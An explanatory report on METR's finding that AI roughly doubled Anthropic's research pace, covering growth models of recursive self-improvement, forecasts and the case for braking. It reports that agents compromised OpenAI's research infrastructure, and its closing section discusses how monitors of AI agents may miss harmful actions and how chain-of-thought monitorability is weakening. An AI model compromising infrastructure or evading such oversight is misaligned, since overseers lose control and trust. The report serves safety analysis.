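The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. It is also based on a single assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

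This assumption matters because the scores don't determine how far apart the levels of difficulty are. If the analyst spreads the hardest tasks further apart, recent models appear to have improved more. Fithian's re-analysis of time horizons had the same problem. At a value of 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain, so the benchmark data alone can't establish that Anthropic's progress has doubled.

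METR offers two explanations for why the figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, so the old rate of progress was higher than it appears and 1.9 exaggerates the change. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the rivals' scores are a bad guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 may be more accurate. The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

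Another uncertainty is whether Anthropic's progress became faster or jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The public models alone could support a single jump, because Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier Claude models, but the unreleased models make that hard to argue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding them raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, to about 1.9.

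dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than two points. dprkay believes they are versions of the same underlying models, which would mean that the chart has fewer independent observations than dots.

Most of METR's team settled on "about twice". Their judgment can be firmer than the benchmark analysis because it also drew on other evidence, most of which is secret.

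### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress as of October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

Faster growth in training compute was an obvious possible cause of the acceleration, because companies have usually improved their models partly by training them on more chips. METR had Anthropic's compute data and said it could confidently rule out this explanation. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

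Brinsa relays another researcher's account of how AI might raise the pace. Coding an idea used to take a day or two, so researchers skipped some experiments. With AI, they test many more ideas. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The polls did not cover the value of the extra work, and in METR's own surveys and trials people have often overestimated their gains.

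A figure that large is more consistent with a mere doubling of progress than it seems. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates the uplift researchers would need for progress to double. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from *compute multipliers*, which are improvements in method that give the same capability for less training compute. Suppose compute multipliers used to supply two thirds of progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, their contribution must rise from ⅔ to 1⅔ of the old total for progress to double, so researchers must find them 2.5 times as fast. If compute multipliers used to supply half of progress, researchers must find them three times as fast.

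Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a formula like Redwood Research's, but gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, with an exponent of 0.5 each. If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Redwood Research's figure for a doubling of speed was about 5 times, without that adjustment.

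The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. The calculation does show that the two figures could both be true, which many readers of the emoji poll might have doubted.

For now, AI mostly helps people do research. Chan and Huamani quote METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers reported significant "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions could come soon. METR's understanding is consistent with Anthropic's own index, which showed no R&D work at AL5 in August.

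METR also saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months. According to Globaia, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it may have missed some.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The omitted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says its reasons for attributing the current pace to AI are also missing.

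These redactions do the most damage to the report's central claim, the 80% figure, because a reader who doubts it has nothing to examine. Other people can dispute the slope of the AECI because METR published a chart.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, though. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it. A second group of experts might well have chosen a different number from the same data, which is a good reason to want their assessment too.

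Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If they would, publishing them would work against any attempt to slow the field down. That would not rule out showing them to someone outside the company, and Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

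The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out important details about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa, it said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said that an overall factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

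In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report overall understated the acceleration. Describing 1.97 as less than 2 was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

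Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a check METR had planned of how the company divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question. This doesn't affect the estimate of acceleration. But Anthropic says it wants safety research to keep up with capabilities, and people have to trust that it divides its compute accordingly, because METR can't confirm it.

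### Do public benchmarks show the same thing?

Public benchmarks do show an acceleration, but it came earlier, in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI associates the change with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. It warns that index estimates from before 2023 are unreliable.

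AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that acceleration, so a nearly twofold speed-up can happen without AI doing much of the research. The best argument against METR's attribution is based on this.

The argument comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short notes begun in 2024. nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which led the field for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about 2, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup shouldn't be explained by the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

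If Anthropic made the switch late, its progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which METR lists as a possible reason for overestimating the acceleration. A late switch might also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since some of them had already sped up during the earlier period.

A company can get more from the same total training compute by moving some of it from the first stage of training to reinforcement learning, so ruling out faster growth in the total doesn't answer the objection. METR saw how Anthropic's training compute was distributed and could have checked for this, but readers can't tell what it found. METR also concedes part of the objection by giving non-AI factors a large role in late 2025 and attributing a majority to AI only by October 2026.

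OpenAI's progress could help test whether agents are now a major cause of AI progress. Its researchers' use of agents more than tripled over the summer of 2026, long after it switched to reasoning models. If agents are a major cause, the rate at which its models improve should be accelerating a second time. The capability index in OpenAI's November report is the best place to check, and an index built from internal models would show a change before public benchmarks did. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, decides what goes into its own index, so a second acceleration would be much more convincing if it also appeared in Epoch AI's index.

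### Forecasts and doubts

The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

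In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects full automation of AI R&D much sooner, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it later. Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing for months.

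Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work. METR similarly warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

Even within those tasks, scores are approaching the benchmarks' maximum, which makes the index more fragile. In the formula above, a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to about 67%. On a test with 200 questions, the first rise takes only two more correct answers, so a couple of faulty questions could hide a real gain or produce a false one. Anthropic can add harder benchmarks, but their questions also need clear answers.

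Results from open-ended work are much less impressive so far. Kinniment and colleagues, in tests published two weeks after the assessment, found that models could not design a useful AI evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents they tested could not produce an acceptable conference paper. But these results show how good the models are, not how fast they are improving, which is what METR estimated. Models can be bad at open-ended research and still be improving at it twice as fast as before. Measuring that rate would require giving the same open-ended projects to several generations of models, including Anthropic's unreleased ones, and having people grade the results, which is slow and expensive.

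## Growth models: whether the speed-up would feed on itself

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This speed-up could be a one-time gain, with progress continuing at the new pace. It could also fade as the remaining ideas get harder to find, or grow as each model does better research than the last. One year of data from one company is too little to distinguish these possibilities, so economists have turned to growth models. Much of their disagreement is about the value of one parameter, r.

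### The simplest model

Most of these models adapt work from 1995 by the economist Charles Jones on how growth depends on new ideas. A simple version for AI software is:

growth rate of A = c × (L^α × K^(1−α))^λ × A^(−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Software quality: how much useful work a given amount of compute does |
| L | Research labour, from people or AI |
| K | Experiment compute |
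| α | How much labour matters relative to experiment compute, from 0 to 1 |
| λ | How much extra research effort helps (below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work) |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises |
| c | A constant that sets the overall speed |

The growth rate is proportional, so A doubles at regular intervals if the rate is constant. If L and K never changed, the last term would slow growth, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helps only once. AI companies have kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips.

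Now suppose AI supplies the research labour and the company buys no more chips. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI research work, so L doubles too, while K stays the same. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^(αλ), and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if αλ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that

r = αλ/β

is greater than 1. If r is below 1, growth slows down. With β = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

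| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 15 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.9 years |

Even if r is below 1, AI could greatly speed up progress for a time, because r only describes what happens after AI takes over the labour, and the takeover itself could bring a large jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated that fully automating AI R&D would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Suppose automation cuts the time software quality takes to double from eight months to one. At r = 0.7, progress would then slow down, but it would take ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, to return to the old pace. Those ten doublings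 would take about two and a half years, compared with nearly seven at the old pace.

### Why a runaway must stop

At r = 1.2, the doubling times in the table shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, about 3.9 years. A would then be infinite, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, expresses doubt that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The usual view is that A follows the curve for a while and then levels off as it approaches some limit. The curve could still fit over a very large range of capabilities.

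If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that software, chip technology and chip production will all reach such limits eventually, and that progress could slow long before then because of diminishing returns or regulation. The practical question is how far today's systems are from those limits, which r does not measure.

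### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has yet observed AI supplying all the labour at a frontier developer, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the work. In those years, software improved at a fairly steady rate while companies kept adding staff. In the formula, steady growth means that the extra research effort exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The ratio λ/β then equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled once a year and quality doubled twice a year, the ratio would be 2.

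Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate is one of the newest. It measures software quality mainly by how efficiently a finished model can reach a fixed score on a science test, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. This efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.51 a year and staff by about 2.36, so r = ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including two by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and one by Erdil and colleagues based on computer chess.

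| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

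Four of the five ranges include 1, so these estimates can't show whether progress would speed up or fade. The underlying data are also poor. Tadepalli pools four measures of efficiency growth, and the lowest is about a thirteenth of the highest. The estimate of r would be about 1.4 using only the highest measure and about 0.1 using only the lowest. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

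Comparing these numbers to 1 raises a further problem. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which amounts to setting α = 1. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and both grew at the same rate in the past, the 1.07 has to be multiplied by 0.5. That gives about 0.54, which is too low for a runaway. Davidson and Houlden adjust for compute, but they also adjust upward because the AIs doing the research would become smarter as well as more numerous. The upward adjustment is reasonable because, as Forethought points out, a model of efficiency alone describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. But nobody has good data on how large the adjustment should be.

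### Cheaper researchers and better ones

Tadepalli tries to separate these two kinds of improvement. In the usual model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do.

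For the acceleration to last, AI then has to get cheaper to run, or the company will have too few AI researchers to spread over the tasks they can do. AI also has to take over new tasks quickly enough, or the tasks only humans can do will limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. Each condition has its own version of r, and both values have to be above 1.

The efficiency version is the 1.07 above. For the other version, Tadepalli converts METR's time horizons into a share of research tasks and uses that to get a value of 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure only reflects how widely the published inputs vary, so it isn't the probability of an explosion.

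The 3.45 figure is probably too generous. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon, but METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of tasks around that length. METR's tasks also require little of the judgment that agents lacked in the NeurIPS experiment. But efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, so the result depends mainly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

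### A threshold of 15% per point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) connects the question to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Based on past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If ideas get harder to find at the rate the paper assumes, the next doubling takes twice the research effort. For the speed-up to sustain itself, those 4.5 points therefore have to make the company's research at least twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

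Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code. At 15% per point, research productivity should have risen about tenfold between the two models. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Using that figure, and assuming there was no gain when 3.7 Sonnet came out, they get only about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seems to be getting stronger.

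The true figure may be lower than 9%, because research also needs compute. Under Redwood Research's formula, quadrupling labour only about doubles research output, which comes to about 5% per point.

But the threshold may be too high. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. If that estimate is right and research effort grew as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Because the result depends on this disputed input, the calculation can't rule out a runaway. The newest data points also matter most, and averaging all 16 hides any recent increase.

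### Whether labour can replace compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to a runaway speed-up. Even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The reply is that better researchers need fewer chips, because they choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

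Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that a shortage of compute never stops a runaway, although ideas becoming harder to find still might. If σ is exactly 1, the formula for r above applies. If σ is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on research effort, and a runaway is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

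The ceiling can be low. If σ is 0.5 and labour and compute start out equally important, ten times the labour with the same compute gives only 1.8 times the research effort, and even unlimited labour would only double it.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. When they counted raw compute, Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute.

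Then they counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its biggest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though chips became cheaper. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

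Neither estimate is very reliable. They come from only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate can't show what companies do when that number changes. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may define research compute differently.

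A company could find out much more by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra chips to others. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment and a cheaper version in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

METR's findings offer some indirect evidence about σ. If Anthropic's progress really doubled because of AI labour, while its compute for experiments grew no faster than before, σ can't be close to zero at present. The speed-up could still reach a ceiling at a higher level.

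Training compute could also become a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work both 2026 papers use, found that most past gains in algorithms help mainly in large models. Of a roughly 6,900-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. Even capable AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips might therefore run out of improvements that work at the model size those chips can train. But people made those discoveries while compute was growing fast, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited bigger models. AI systems with no prospect of more chips might look for methods that work in smaller ones.

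### Testing Cotra's calculation

In November, Cotra used the same kind of formula in reverse to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. By this estimate, compute multipliers would have to be found 2 to 3 times as fast, which would require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast, or perhaps 10 times once the easier ideas run out.

The first step depends on how much of the doubling AI caused, which METR guesses was 80%. If compute multipliers used to supply two thirds of progress, this lowers the required speed-up in finding them from 2.5 times to 2.2 times, which hardly changes the conclusion.

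The second step matters far more because it depends on the weight of labour. Cotra uses 0.5, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible.

| Weight of labour (α) | Labour speed-up needed for multipliers 2× as fast | Labour speed-up needed for multipliers 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |

The formula also assumes that σ is 1. If it were 0.5, with the equal weights used earlier, no amount of extra labour could make researchers find multipliers 2.5 times as fast. Something other than AI, such as more compute for experiments or a change in training methods, would then have to explain at least part of the doubling.

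Cotra's figures describe making researchers faster, which helps more than adding researchers. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people. Leaving λ out of the calculation is justified here because a person who works faster doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. Leaving it out is less clearly justified for a researcher who runs twenty agents at once, because those agents can easily duplicate one another's work.

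The last step, from 4–9 to 10, may be too small. Suppose staff and experiment compute both used to grow 2.3-fold a year, just enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. Continuing to find multipliers 2.5 times as fast would require total labour to grow about 28-fold a year, if labour and compute have equal weight and compute grows as before. Hiring would supply a factor of 2.3, so AI's uplift would have to grow about twelvefold a year. Starting from about 6, it would have to reach 12 after three months and 22 after six.

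On these assumptions, Anthropic needs a rapidly growing uplift just to stay at double speed. Staff reported an uplift of about 4× in March and 12× in October, which would be nearly sevenfold growth a year, though this comparison is very rough because the polls asked different people in different ways. That growth is too slow with equal weights, but just enough if labour's weight is 0.7, which lowers the requirement to about sixfold a year.

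Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The calculation assumes the acceleration will compound but doesn't show that it will. A company can get a large speed-up from AI and still slip back toward its old pace if the uplift stops growing.

### Harder ideas, long training runs and scarce data

The simple model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and every estimate of r reflects how much this slowed human researchers. But the model assumes that the difficulty rises smoothly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce a growth spurt that ends when the parts AI helps less start to limit progress. For example, a spurt in code that makes chips run faster would end once the chips were nearly fully used. But AI could then move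 on to the next part, as human researchers do. This is plausible where a computer can score the result, but less so for inventing a new architecture, which is harder to test.

Training runs cause a different kind of delay, because a new model can't help with research until it finishes training. The equation assumes that every improvement helps immediately. Forethought shows that if each turn of the loop takes some minimum time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per turn.

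This rules out the mathematical singularity but not very fast growth. Suppose each round of improvement takes three months, the first doubles capability, and each later gain is the square of the one before. After a year, the four gains of 2, 4, 16 and 256 times would multiply capability by more than 32,000. Some improvements also don't take that long, since an agent can edit its harness in minutes. The length of a training run therefore matters most if each round brings only a modest gain.

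Data could be scarce as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that software progress includes learning the same skills from less data. Its example is the human ability to learn, which evolved for hunting on the savanna and also works for string theory. The example shows that such a learning method is possible, but AI researchers would still have to find one. The essay also concedes, in its full title, that data will slow an explosion down.

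Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that models will become central to their own development, but that many small sources of friction will add up. Each turn of the loop would lose some efficiency, so progress would look more linear than exponential. This resembles a low r in the simple model. METR's report is some evidence against this argument, since METR saw no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months.

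Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. Forethought notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. Their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Similarly, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points to the capabilities index, so a straight line on that index can represent exponential growth in compute and efficiency.

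### The pace of human and organizational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative, but argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of society's transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They reject the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks.

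This is mainly a claim about what happens outside AI companies, so it could be right even if r is well above 1. A hospital may need years to change how it treats patients, while an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration of this kind, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but the wider economy hardly speeds up.

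However, the two are connected because companies need revenue from AI to buy chips, and they earn less when customers are slow to adopt it. Cunningham and colleagues say that if growth in compute remains important, even minor obstacles to using AI will slow further growth. They also cite political resistance. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

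One reply is that investors fund much of the spending and care more about future revenue than present sales. Another is that a loop driven only by software wouldn't need more chips, but this works only if labour can replace compute, which depends on the same unknown value of σ. A third is that superintelligence would get around slow organizations, but this assumes that the loop has already gone a long way, so it can't be used to show that the loop will get that far.

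### Forecasts of when the loop closes

In May 2026, Clark forecast a better than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so entirely on its own. In the interview with Axios, Clark based this on a technological trend that "if anything" would speed up. The forecast is about autonomy and could come true without a runaway speed-up, because an AI might train its successor unaided even if each new improvement were harder to make than the last.

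METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress in effective compute (training compute and better algorithms combined) as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

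When they were told to assume that AI could beat people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. So the forecasters disagreed partly about whether automation would lead to acceleration. With only 18 participants, the exact percentages mean little.

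Forecasts made after METR's November report are much more aggressive. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who extended the trend in Anthropic's own R&D data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. The first prediction extends a trend that had reached 26% in August, but the second has less support because none of the measured work was fully autonomous at that point.

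The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Superintelligence would follow by 2030, or plausibly as early as 2027. Patel relies on METR's report and on AI's rapid progress in areas with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This evidence is a good guide to how AI will do on the parts of AI research that a program can score, but a weaker guide to how well it will choose research directions. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with critics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

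*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

These November forecasts shouldn't count as independent confirmations of one another, because several rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's data. If a change in training methods caused most of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI, several of the forecasts would be too early for the same reason.

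## Why self-improvement is treated as a reason to brake

Supporters of a brake mainly fear that people will lose control of AI systems that build their own successors. Speed alone is not a reason to brake, because faster AI research could bring new medicines sooner as well as new dangers. Fortune reported that Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Companies share some of the worry but use milder language. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

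The argument for a brake combines five claims:

- Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix faults.
- People check a shrinking share of the work.
- A flaw in one model can pass to the model it builds, and grow.
- The leading company may pull far ahead, which makes everyone reluctant to wait.
- A brake takes so long to build that the work has to start before the loop closes.

The evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

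### Less time to find and fix faults

When a model misbehaves, its developer has to notice the problem, work out why it happened, and change the training. If this takes a month and AI has doubled the pace of progress, the rest of the field advances as far in that month as it used to in two.

Faster research is only a problem if safety work speeds up less than capabilities research. Suppose new capabilities bring 10 faults a month and the safety staff can fix 12. If capabilities research becomes twice as fast and safety work 1.5 times as fast, 20 faults appear each month and the staff fix 18, so the backlog grows by two a month. If both double, the staff still keep up.

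METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast. Progress in alignment is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, because alignment has no equivalent of the capabilities index. OpenAI says it can't assume that alignment and safety will keep pace.

Developers can also make time for safety work by stopping other work. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures.

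Extra time is only useful if researchers have models they can learn from. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently as agents, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Amodei thinks researchers can see what goes wrong in today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

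### People check a shrinking share of the work

An engineer can read everything one agent does, but nobody can do that for thousands of agents. Companies therefore use monitors, often AI models themselves, to read agents' actions and block or report suspicious ones.

Anthropic published figures on its monitoring of AI agents for August 2026, when it had about 30,000 at work. The monitoring blocked roughly one action in 47,000. Each week it also flagged about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) and sent about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

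These figures include only the actions that the monitors blocked, so they can't be used to tell how many harmful actions the monitors missed. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors are too lenient. Suppose each agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the monitors block about 640 a day in total, all of them harmful. If the monitors catch 90% of harmful actions, about 70 a day get through. If they catch half, about 640 a day get through.

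The figures also don't show whether the right 50 transcripts reached people. Most flags may be false alarms, in which case 50 could be plenty. People could estimate how much the monitors miss by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, Anthropic could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts were harmful. Even then, a million unflagged transcripts could include nearly 1,000 harmful ones.

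Monitors also depend on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI trains models on the outcome of this reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so training gives a model no direct incentive to keep misaligned ideas out of its chain of thought. But OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

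Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, see a similar trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

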